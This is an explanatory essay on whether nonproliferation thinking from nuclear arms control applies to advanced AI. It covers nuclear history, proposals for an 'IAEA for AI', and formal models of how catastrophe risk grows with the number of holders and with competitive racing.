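# Nonproliferation and powerful AI: does risk grow with the number of actors who hold a technology?

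## What nonproliferation means and how it came to be applied to AI

Nonproliferation is the branch of arms control that tries to keep a dangerous technology in few hands. It rests on the claim that a technology one careful holder might manage becomes dangerous when many hold it. A holder is any state, company, group or person able to use the dangerous capability. Governments developed the idea for nuclear weapons, and since 2023 companies, researchers and heads of government have proposed applying parts of it to artificial intelligence.

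The US president, Kennedy (1963), made a classic statement of the claim in *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, televised on 26 July 1963. The day before, negotiators in Moscow had concluded the treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Four countries then had nuclear weapons. Kennedy expected "a small but significant number of nations" to gain the means to build them within several years, and asked viewers to imagine the weapons in "so many hands". He foresaw a greater chance of accidental war, great powers having to step into local conflicts, and "no chance of effective disarmament". He was arguing for a treaty that the Senate had yet to approve, and he did not estimate how much danger each new nuclear power would add.

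### Nonproliferation and its neighbours

Nonproliferation aims to stop more actors from acquiring a weapon, and in principle it is compatible with existing holders keeping everything they have. People often confuse it with three other policies. Under disarmament, existing holders give up their weapons. Arms limitation lets them keep weapons but restricts the number, type or testing. Deterrence aims to prevent the use of weapons by making a potential attacker expect ruinous retaliation.

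One agreement can serve several of these purposes. The test ban limited what the existing powers could test, and it also served nonproliferation by binding them not to help anyone else test in the forbidden environments. It was not disarmament. Kennedy told viewers that it would not reduce stockpiles, halt production or restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that living with the bomb has been "somewhat more tractable" thanks to several structures that reinforce one another: deterrence, a nonproliferation regime, international verification, US alliances, and negotiated restraint between nuclear-armed states. This makes it hard to credit any one of them with the result.

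The policies can also conflict. A state that relies on its own nuclear weapons for deterrence has little credibility when it tells others that they need none. The Non-Proliferation Treaty addresses this through a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament.

Specialists distinguish horizontal proliferation, the spread of a technology to new holders, from vertical proliferation, the growth of what existing holders have. If a fifth country had tested a bomb in 1963, that would have been horizontal proliferation, while a larger American arsenal would have been vertical. With AI, proliferation is horizontal when a new company matches the leaders and vertical when a leading company trains a stronger model. A policy could keep the number of holders constant while each became more dangerous every year, and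 counting holders would not reveal the added danger.

### Four reasons why more holders might mean more risk

Kennedy's address runs together four worries that need different evidence and different remedies.

Each new government, group or individual that holds a technology might decide to do harm with it, so the risk of deliberate use grows with the number of holders. Kennedy spoke of a bomb launched "by a madman or by an enemy". How much the risk grows depends on who the new holders are. A handful of additional governments may add little, since each has cities it could lose in retaliation. But if millions of individuals gain the capability, at least one of them will be dangerous, even if nearly all are harmless.

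Accidents can happen without ill will. They depend on competence, equipment, haste and the quality of communication, and a new holder of a technology may do worse on all of these than an experienced one. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda traces some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban missile crisis, to misperception, poor communication, misaligned incentives and "organizational pathologies" rather than to the bomb itself. This supports the view that organisations holding nuclear weapons have accidents. It is weaker support for the view that the number of holders is the problem, since the two main parties to the Cuban crisis were the two largest nuclear powers.

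Each new holder adds its own risk and also becomes a possible source of further spread, because it can sell the technology, give it to an ally, or lose it to a thief. Even a single holder can leak. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) recounts Toby Ord's study of how Soviet spies got through the security of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme. Ord concluded that AI developers with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, would still see their key ideas leak, with rivals close behind.

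Monitoring and agreement also get harder. Inspectors have more sites to visit, and negotiators have more parties to satisfy, any one of which can spoil a deal. Even noticing that a new actor has the technology can be difficult. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, American aircraft picked up radioactive traces in the atmosphere, but analysts kept disagreeing about whether a weapon had caused them, and President Truman seems to have doubted the Soviet bomb for years afterwards. Panda, who describes this episode in the Federation of American Scientists report, expects that news of a comparable AI breakthrough may also spread slowly. Difficulty in monitoring doesn't cause a catastrophe by itself, but it makes the other three dangers harder to see and correct.

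Per-holder risk is the probability that one holder causes a catastrophe in a given period, whether deliberately or by accident. The simple case for nonproliferation assumes that this risk stays roughly the same as the number of holders rises, which is disputable. Per-holder risk might fall if newcomers deter old holders from attacking, or rise if they make everyone nervous. Panda notes that specialists have argued over the consequences of nuclear proliferation for decades without settling the matter.

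### What AI has in place of a bomb programme

To build a nuclear weapon, a state needs above all material that is very hard to make. Only two isotopes, one of uranium and one of plutonium, are suitable for the core of a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can specify in advance how much of either counts as a "significant quantity". The agency uses accounting, measurement and inspection to check that nobody diverts such material to weapons. These practices are called nuclear safeguards.

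An AI developer starts with computer chips, data and know-how. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (2025) that the new systems learn from data, whereas older software followed explicit instructions. This learning, called training, runs on large numbers of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. A program gradually adjusts billions of numbers, called model weights, until the model predicts text or completes tasks well. Compute is the processing power used to train the model and to run it afterwards.

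Training a model is expensive, but the resulting weights are a computer file that costs almost nothing to copy. Anyone with a copy and enough compute can run the model without repeating the training. Unlike someone who steals a single bomb, someone who steals the weights can run as many copies of the model as their chips allow.

Most people never have a copy of the model. They send requests to a company's servers and get answers back, while the company keeps the weights. This hosted access gives the company a good deal of control. It can refuse requests, keep records, close accounts or withdraw the model. It can also build in model safeguards, measures that keep the model from helping with harmful acts. Unlike nuclear safeguards, these are restraints on the product itself and involve no inspectors. The company loses most of this control when someone else has the weights. That person can run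 the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the company cannot recall the copy. An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for anyone to download.

This makes it hard to count the holders of a dangerous AI capability. A customer with hosted access does not hold the capability while the safeguards work, but becomes a holder once a trick bypasses them, even without possessing the model. Participants in the February 2026 roundtable behind the Federation of American Scientists report thought AI was more susceptible than fissile material to misuse by a wide variety of actors, even with safeguards in place. The same model might therefore have one holder, the company that hosts it, or as many holders as there are people with accounts.

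Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium, but the likeness is limited. As a heading in Panda's essay puts it, "fissile material is not compute". Nobody can state how much compute makes a system dangerous, because data quality, training methods and model design also matter a great deal. Private firms also make and distribute most chips, whereas states have always monopolised the material in weapons programmes. Policymakers still keep returning to chips, mainly because they have nothing better to inspect. *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, explains that even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, and that techniques for reading a model's inner workings cannot yet reassure an outside party. Hardware, by contrast, is physical, so an authority can control its movement.

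### Frontier capability and fixed capability

Much of the disagreement about AI nonproliferation comes from people talking about different targets. Some mean frontier capability, which is what the best models can do at a given time and rises as models improve. Others mean a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a known pathogen, which costs less to reach over time.

Official definitions of "frontier AI" tend to blur relative and absolute standards. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 governments and the EU signed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, applied the term to highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, as Computer Weekly's *AI Summit* reported. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) applies it to models that have a larger training run than any before them, which at the time meant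 about a hundred trillion trillion calculations, and that might threaten security. The security criterion is absolute, but the size criterion is relative, so a model loses the label as larger ones are trained, even though its abilities haven't changed.

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND report (Vermeer, 2024), compared the governance of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. It found that nuclear-style international governance may suit AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and depends on physical assets that an authority can monitor. It found genetic engineering a better model for AI that is accessible but may still pose great risks. The same capability can move from the first category to the second as it gets cheaper. At first it may resemble a bomb programme because only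 a few rich companies can build it, but a few years later a small laboratory may be able to build it too, and it would be just as harmful.

### How the nuclear comparison entered AI policy

Scholars had proposed an AI agency modeled on the IAEA by 2021, but the idea became prominent in May 2023. That month, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any that then existed. Under their proposal, projects above some threshold of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Models well below the threshold would be exempt. They also wrote that the cost of building superintelligence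 was falling each year and the number of builders was rising fast, which is a reason to doubt that anyone could simply stop it.

Objections came within weeks. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023), Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation specialist, granted that the agency might seem a reasonable model at first, since its inspections give confidence that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons, but he thought it a poor fit for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023) complained in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that the comparison was distorting the whole conversation about regulation.

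Another gap in OpenAI's 2023 proposal is that it set no limit on how many companies or states might build superintelligence, provided they passed an inspection for safe conduct. Nonproliferation needs an agreement about who may hold the technology at all. For nuclear weapons, that agreement is the NPT, a treaty separate from the IAEA. Belfield likewise proposes both an "IAEA for AI" and a separate "NPT for AI".

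By August 2025 the academic side of this was large enough for a systematic review. Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, searched scholarly databases and the web and found 43 works that explicitly draw on nuclear history, theory or institutions to make recommendations about AI. They fall into four problem areas:

- Early development and governance of a transformative technology. These works study the years around 1945, and above all the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. One common reading is that the Soviet Union refused because the plan seemed designed to lock in American dominance.
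- International security risks and strategy. Here are the studies of races and deterrence, and most of the proposals that are nonproliferation in the strict sense, including the 2025 *Superintelligence Strategy* paper, which would keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. Most of these scholars decline to call AI competition as a whole an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.
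- International institutions and agreements, where the "IAEA for AI" belongs.
- Domestic safety regulation, with lessons from nuclear power on risk thresholds, liability and the reporting of incidents. This area has little to do with the number of holders.

The works on institutions criticize the IAEA model, citing the agency's trouble with enforcement, the difficulty of tracking software compared with material, the speed of AI development, the role of private firms, and the lack of any shared alarm like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many would rather combine parts of several institutions than copy one. Some disagree with this criticism. Mauricio Baker's study of arms control verification found that verifying compliance with an AI treaty might become no harder than with nuclear ones, if governments concentrate on chips and prepare the methods early. But Hatz relays a warning from Girish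 Sastry and colleagues, who advocate controls on compute, that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware.

Hatz nonetheless finds the comparison useful because it supplies a vocabulary for strategic problems, shows what is likely to fail, and makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. None of these uses requires AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike, and even a nuclear policy that would plainly fail for AI can be instructive. This seems right, but it defends the analogy only as an aid to thought and leaves open whether nonproliferation would work for AI. The review also included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and went on to recommend something for AI, so it omits scholars who find the comparison useless and ignore it.

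Governments have since taken up parts of the idea. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 22 September 2026 leaders and ministers of 21 countries, with the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not sign. The next day the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) records that France, which chaired the meeting, made a horizontal proliferation argument without using the term, saying that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within reach of more people. The American delegate replied that such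 talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in an interview that he was not very enthusiastic about "AI governance" and thought it nearly impossible to cover what happens in Russia, China and the United States under one scheme (RIA Novosti, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом*, 2026). He preferred some common criteria and direct work with the leading companies to secure certain minimum guarantees, much as the agency works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear corporation.

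## How risk changes with the number of actors: the models

If every holder poses the same risk and none affects another's, a simple formula gives the total risk. Both assumptions are false to some degree, and much of the disagreement about proliferation is over whether the formula therefore overstates or understates the risk, so it is mainly useful as a baseline to correct.

### Independent holders with equal risk

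Let p be the per-holder risk in one year and n the number of holders. A single holder gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. If the holders are independent, so that one holder's luck has no bearing on another's, all of them get through with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is the remainder:

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose, for illustration rather than as an estimate, that p is 1%. The total risk is then 2.0% a year with two holders, 8.6% with nine, and 63% with a hundred. When there are few holders, the total is close to n times p. With a hundred holders, multiplying gives 100%, which is too high because it counts years with more than one catastrophe more than once. Adding a holder to a group of n raises the total by p(1 − p)^n, so the second holder adds 0.99 percentage points and the hundred-and-first adds 0.37.

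This levelling off is not reassuring, since the hundred-and-first holder is as dangerous as the second and adds less to the risk only because a catastrophe is already likely by then. For disasters that a society can survive and suffer again, the expected number is n × p, which does not level off as n grows. Risk models for AI misuse often take this second form. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) multiplies the number of attacks a year by the probability that an attack succeeds and by the expected harm from each success, so doubling the number of similar attackers doubles the expected harm.

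Over y years the exponent becomes n × y, so nine holders over a decade carry the same risk as one holder over ninety years. At 1% a year, that risk is 60%. If the number of holders is frozen, the risk still accumulates, though more slowly than it would with more holders. Lowering the long-run risk also requires reducing p.

### Sotos's model: what happens when thousands can do it

Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied this arithmetic to whole civilisations. A physician by training, he wanted to know how long a civilisation with radio is likely to last, a quantity that astronomers need when they estimate how many others might be out there. In his model E entities (people, groups or states) each control some means of ending civilisation, each sets it off with probability P a year, and civilisation ends the first time anyone does. The chance of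 still being around after y years is

survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

Setting survival to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time, ln(0.5) / (E × ln(1 − P)). For small P, ln(1 − P) is close to −P, so the median is about 0.7/(E × P) years. If ten times as many people gain the capability, the median falls to a tenth.

Sotos put today's E at about 2, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. For civilization to have a median lifespan of a thousand years, each of them can have no more than a 0.035% chance a year of destroying it. He worried that biotechnology could raise E by several orders of magnitude. To estimate the increase, he searched PubMed, the database of biomedical papers, for work indexed under "genetic techniques" and published from 2008 to 2015. After he removed letters, news and the like, 585,004 publications remained, with about 1.56 million distinct author names.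 About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more papers, and he used this group as a stand-in for the people who could exploit a dangerous new genetic technique if one emerged.

The table shows the results of his formula for that number and for a smaller group of 10,000 people, at several values of P. The last column gives the time until the accumulated risk reaches 1%, which Sotos thought was a more sensible threshold for planning than the median.

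| P, per person per year | Median survival, E = 10,000 | Median survival, E = 180,000 | Time to a 1% risk, E = 180,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 69 years | 3.9 years | 20 days |
| 1 in 10 million | 690 years | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 6,900 years | 390 years | 5.6 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 69,000 years | 3,900 years | 56 years |

Nobody has measured P, which has to cover malice, madness, folly and ineptitude, and no survey could measure it precisely. The model's answer ranges from years to millennia depending on the value of P. The table does show how low P must be for civilisation to last when many people hold the technology. With 180,000 holders, even a one-in-ten-million chance per person per year gives civilisation a median survival time of about four decades.

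The estimate of E is shaky too. Sotos's definition of E requires that someone could build a weapon and deliver it worldwide, but writing five papers that use genetic techniques shows only familiarity with a field. He grants that far fewer people actually engineer organisms. He calls the author count a maximum because some authors publish under several names, but different people also share names, which makes the count too low. More important, the civilisation-ending technique is hypothetical, so the 180,000 are the people who might become holders if somebody discovered it and it turned out to be easy.

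Sotos also holds E constant in his main model. If E grew by 2% a year, the median would fall from 39 years to 29. Defences would lengthen the median, because he no longer counts a person in E once their weapon stops working. He doubts that defences would keep up, since each new attack may need its own remedy, and a remedy has to reach billions of people before the disease does. That is a judgement about biology, and a reader who expects broad defences to arrive early can reasonably reject the more pessimistic rows of the table.

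The assumption that one use is enough to destroy civilisation matters just as much. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares two inventions that would each take a semi-skilled team of five a year to make. One is a single bulky bomb of a few kilotons, and the other is a germ that kills billions from one point of release. Sotos's formula fits the germ but not the bomb, because civilisation might survive dozens of bombings and what matters is how many occur.

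### One reckless holder, and uncertainty about all of them

Real holders differ in how likely they are to cause a catastrophe. If nine careful holders each have a 0.1% chance of causing one each year, their combined risk is about 0.9%, and adding a tenth holder with a 10% chance raises it to 10.8%. It would take about 105 careful holders to match the risk from that one reckless holder, so a policy that only limits the number of holders could exclude a hundred careful ones and still reduce risk less than a policy that excluded the reckless one.

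But a larger group of holders is more likely to include a reckless one. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. If one person in a million is like this, the chance that a randomly chosen group includes at least one is about 0.0009% for nine holders and 63% for a million. Asking who the holders are makes sense for a handful of states, but screening a million people would have to be almost perfect to work. People also don't acquire dangerous skills at random. Sotos points to the extreme case of someone who learns the technique in order to use it, for whom P is 1.

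He goes on to say that spreading P around a given average always shortens survival. This is true when P varies between holders, as with the reckless tenth, but not when the uncertainty is about a value they all share. Suppose a hundred people have a capability, and nobody knows whether it can cause a catastrophe. There is an even chance that p is zero for everyone and an even chance that it is 2%. The average is 1%, as in the first example, but the risk over a year is now half of 87%, or 43%, instead of 63%. If p is zero, all hundred holders are harmless, and adding more would not raise the risk.

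If each holder's p were instead a separate coin toss between zero and 2%, the figure would go back to exactly 63%. The figure therefore depends on whether the uncertainty is about the technology or about the individual holders. This distinction barely matters when there are few holders. For nine, shared uncertainty lowers the figure only from 8.6% to 8.3%.

Shared uncertainty also makes experience informative. If the hundred holders get through a year without a catastrophe, the chance that p is zero rises from 50% to 88%, because such a year would be unlikely if p were 2%. This is why a good record is reassuring, but the reassurance applies to new holders only if they resemble the old ones.

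Failures are also not independent when one cause affects several holders at once. Suppose nine companies rely on the same safety technique, which has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw. Either all nine fail or none does, so the risk is 1%, rather than the 8.6% it would be if their failures were independent. Such correlation makes the number of holders less important, but it may change how they behave. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models firms deciding when to deploy a risky AI system, and finds that a race to the bottom becomes more likely as their technologies become more alike. The paper also describes an opposite temptation, to wait and learn from a rival's experiments.

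### When per-holder risk falls as holders increase

If new nuclear powers make their neighbours more cautious, as some scholars believe, p falls as n grows. The formula shows how far p would have to fall to lower the total risk.

If n holders each carry a risk p, total risk is about n × p as long as that product is small, so total risk falls as n grows only if p drops faster than 1/n. If the number of holders grows from two to nine, per-holder risk must fall to two ninths of its old value, for example from 1% to about 0.22%, to keep total risk the same.

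A single addition requires a smaller fall in p, just over a tenth when going from nine holders to ten. Where holders differ, a newcomer lowers the total risk only if the others together become safer by more than the risk the newcomer brings. A cautious state could meet this condition by frightening two reckless ones into acting more safely, while an unstable state that frightens nobody would not. Anyone arguing that spread is stabilising therefore needs to show that deterrence reduces risk by enough to offset the newcomer's own.

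According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best available combination of model quality and price rose from two to eight within three years. If per-holder risk stayed at 1%, total risk would have risen from 2.0% to 7.7%. Per-holder risk would have had to fall to about 0.25% to keep the total from rising. This counts commercial leaders, who often hold that position for only months, so it is a poor measure of how many actors hold any particular dangerous capability. It does show that the number of actors can quadruple in less time than governments usually need to negotiate a treaty.

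### Pairs of adversaries

The models so far assume that a single actor causes each catastrophe. Wars and arms races need at least two parties, and n holders form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Two holders make one pair, nine make 36 and a hundred make 4,950. If every pair had an independent 1% chance of catastrophic war each year, nine holders would face an annual risk of 30%, compared with 8.6% if the 1% applied to each holder instead of each pair.

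Counting pairs of actors makes it much harder for spread to be stabilising. If the number of pairs grows from one to 36, the risk per pair has to fall below about a thirty-sixth of its old value for total risk to fall.

That is an upper bound, because most pairs are not enemies. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, but few people worry about a war between them. If nine holders split into hostile blocs of four and five, only 20 of the 36 pairs are hostile, and a newcomer who joins one bloc adds hostile pairs only with members of the other. Pairs are also not independent, since one crisis can involve several. Counting pairs is still a useful correction to counting holders when the danger is misreading an opponent, because each new holder and all the existing ones must interpret each other's actions.

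### The unilateralist's curse

Risk can grow with the number of actors who hold a technology, even when all of them are careful, honest and devoted to the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one member of a group can take an action that affects everyone. Each member estimates whether the action would do good, and each estimate contains some error. If the action is harmful, most members will see this and refrain, but a single member who is too optimistic may still take it.

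One of their examples comes from nuclear history. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had decided to keep it secret. Then the staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, worked it out and published it. They believed that secrecy was feeding the Cold War and that ending the secrecy would do more good than harm, even if it helped some countries develop the bomb.

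In the model, each agent's estimate of the act's value is the true value plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the act is harmful, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An agent then acts only if its error exceeds +1, which happens 16% of the time. The independent-holder formula applies again, with p now the probability of an honest mistake. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%, with five.

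The remedy is for each agent to demand stronger evidence when others could also act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold, assuming good and bad acts are equally common. With two agents, each should act only if its own estimate of the act's value exceeds 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1, which cuts the chance that somebody takes the harmful act from about 50% to 9%, while an equally beneficial act, with a true value of +1, still goes ahead 94% of the time. Five agents deciding by majority vote would do better still, approving the harmful act only about 3% of the time.

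Voting can be skewed if only those able to act may vote, because this rule excludes everyone who could have developed the ability but judged it a bad idea. The remaining voters will tend to be enthusiasts.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a plan needs everyone's agreement. Suppose each holder of a technology would join a pause with probability 95%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them would join is 90% with two holders and 63% with nine. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if AI systems that are not dangerous in themselves but can help with AI research spread, more actors can work at the frontier, and a coordinated pause gets harder to arrange.

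Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not obviously support their advice, since much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks who defied their contemporaries. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War and would surely have lost a vote among people with the same clearance. But they suggest that unilateral successes may be more memorable than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, defends the mavericks and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else. This objection is stronger for ordinary whistleblowing or research, where the world can correct a mistake, than for nonproliferation, which concerns cases where a single error is irreversible. The model probably overstates the danger when agents read the same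 reports and make the same errors, since their judgements are then far from independent.

### Races: when competitors make each other careless

Competition can also raise p directly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is capability minus safety, the highest score wins, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only one AI is built, so the number of teams can affect the risk only through how carefully they behave. The enmity e measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where it doesn't care who builds the AI, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

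Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, its own included. All choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that trims its safety by a tiny amount ε gains ε/μ in its chance of winning, and a win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. The cost of trimming is the extra danger in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

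s = μ/(e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. The number of rivals doesn't change the gain from cutting a corner. It shrinks the cost, because a team in a crowded field rarely gets to build the AI it has made more dangerous.

If teams know their own capability but not that of others, only weak teams take risks, because strong ones expect to win without them. If every team knows every team's capability, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, because a close rival forces it to take fewer precautions. The table shows the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas at an enmity of 0.5.

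| What teams know | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

With μ = 1, skimping on safety can make up for any lack of skill, and extra teams raise the risk in all three rows. With μ = 5, skill matters much more. Extra teams still raise the risk when capabilities are public, but they lower it from 3.0% to 1.3% when each team knows only its own capability, because the best of five teams is less likely than the best of two to be a weak team with a reason to gamble. Armstrong and colleagues state that extra teams strictly increase the danger in the first and third rows. But under their formula for the first row, the risk stays at zero if complete safety is the best choice for both two teams and five, as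 the table shows.

The model makes two extreme assumptions, that even the smallest lead guarantees victory and that the losers' systems never hurt anyone. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the first assumption and find that races are usually more dangerous the more surely a small lead brings victory. The second assumption leaves out the danger from everyone who holds the technology, which is what the independent-holder formula counts.

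*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. When a fixed pool of industry resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good, because a firm that drops out is still exposed to a catastrophe caused by the others. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports a further result, that giving firms more resources can improve safety when there are few of them. Limiting firms' computing power can therefore reduce safety if the number of competitors is also limited.

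*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how the number of competing labs affects the probability of catastrophe while AI goes from automating software engineering for machine learning to surpassing human experts in every field. The probability is 53% with two labs, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The 75% is an input taken from a published scenario, so the model's contribution is the change in risk as labs are added, and the levels are not forecasts. Gan assumes that the industry's combined hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, so the whole increase comes from labs working faster. Two labs devote 11% of their compute to making models more capable, and three devote 50%. Four or five devote 95%, the most the model allows, which is why the risk is no higher with five labs than with four.

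In a second version of Gan's model, each lab does add its own hazard, so the 1/n test applies again. Beyond three labs, each may race less hard as others join, so per-lab risk can fall. In the cases Gan computed, for one to five labs, it never fell fast enough to keep total risk from rising, though he doesn't prove that it never could. In his model, many labs could avoid a race if they all published their capability findings at once. None could then get ahead, and they would slow to the pace a common rule would set. He adds that foreign rivals, which the model omits, would read the findings too.

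Even when the number of competitors is fixed at two, the risk from each can vary widely. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms whose profits both end if a disaster strikes, and where the hazard grows as the leading firm's capability outruns safety research. If the firms respond only to the current state of the race, racing is the only stable outcome when the hazard is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can persist in between. A more dangerous technology can therefore make its holders more careful, provided they recognise the danger and share in the loss. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress for a while before releasing a product, because it can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capability could make a race more dangerous. The results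 differ because their teams choose only once, while the two firms here can watch each other and react.

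## Nuclear weapons: why nine states have them and not twenty-five

Any estimate of nuclear risk has to start from the number of states with nuclear weapons. American officials spent decades trying to predict that number, and their predictions were nearly always too high.

### The forecasts

In March 1963, four months before the test-ban address, Kennedy said there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of four by 1970, and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful" in the test-ban talks (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. The Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) quotes his earlier warning that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964; the actual number was five.

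The 1963 forecast drew on a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had sent Kennedy in February. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy 2004) reproduces its main table. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. He thought many others could follow as the cost fell to between a half and a fifth of its level at the time. Only China and Israel had nuclear weapons by 1973. India tested a device in 1974, and South Africa later built six bombs and gave them up. The other four states never built any.

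India's test set off a second round of alarm. The Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared by the NSC Under Secretaries Committee* records officials' fear of a "chain reaction" in which perhaps ten more states would acquire some nuclear capability. The CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975), an analyst's essay and not an official agency position, named ten that "could conceivably" have nuclear explosives by 1985: Taiwan, South Korea, Pakistan, Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, Iran, Egypt and Spain. Of these, only Pakistan and South Africa built them. North Korea, the newest nuclear state, is on neither McNamara's list nor the CIA's.

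Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed six decades of proliferation forecasts and found them far too pessimistic, with outside experts more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. In the early years, the experts' main mistake was to assume that countries able to build a bomb would build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country able to build nuclear weapons had yet resisted the temptation. But the British analysts Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated that Canada had been able to build them since 1957, and Canada was hostile to the idea. Beaton later became pessimistic too, and in 1966 he thought there could be 32 potential nuclear states by 1995.

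Agreement among so many forecasters was weaker evidence than it seemed because their errors were not independent. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that American experts and policymakers shared one view of nuclear history, a "proliferation paradigm", which shaped their expectations.

Still, it is a little unfair to call Kennedy's forecast a plain failure. It was conditional, and governments then acted, agreeing to the test ban that summer and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) five years later. One would expect few nuclear states whether the warning was wrong or people heeded it.

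### Who acquired weapons and who gave them up

| Date | State | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | United States | First test; bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1949 | Soviet Union | First test; Russia later took over the arsenal |
| 1952 | Britain | First test |
| 1960 | France | First test |
| 1964 | China | First test |
| 1967 | Israel | Built a bomb in secret and has never confirmed it |
| 1974 | India | First test, officially "peaceful"; tested weapons in 1998 |
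| 1989 | South Africa | Ended its programme, then dismantled its six bombs |
| 1991 | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine | Inherited Soviet weapons; gave up the last by 1996 |
| 1998 | Pakistan | First tests |
| 2006 | North Korea | First test |

Five states built nuclear weapons in the first two decades of the nuclear age. In the six decades since, five more have done so, and one of those, South Africa, has disarmed. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine are weaker examples of disarmament. They gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory in return for economic help and security assurances, but Moscow had kept control of the launch codes, so they may never have held the weapons in the sense of being able to use them.

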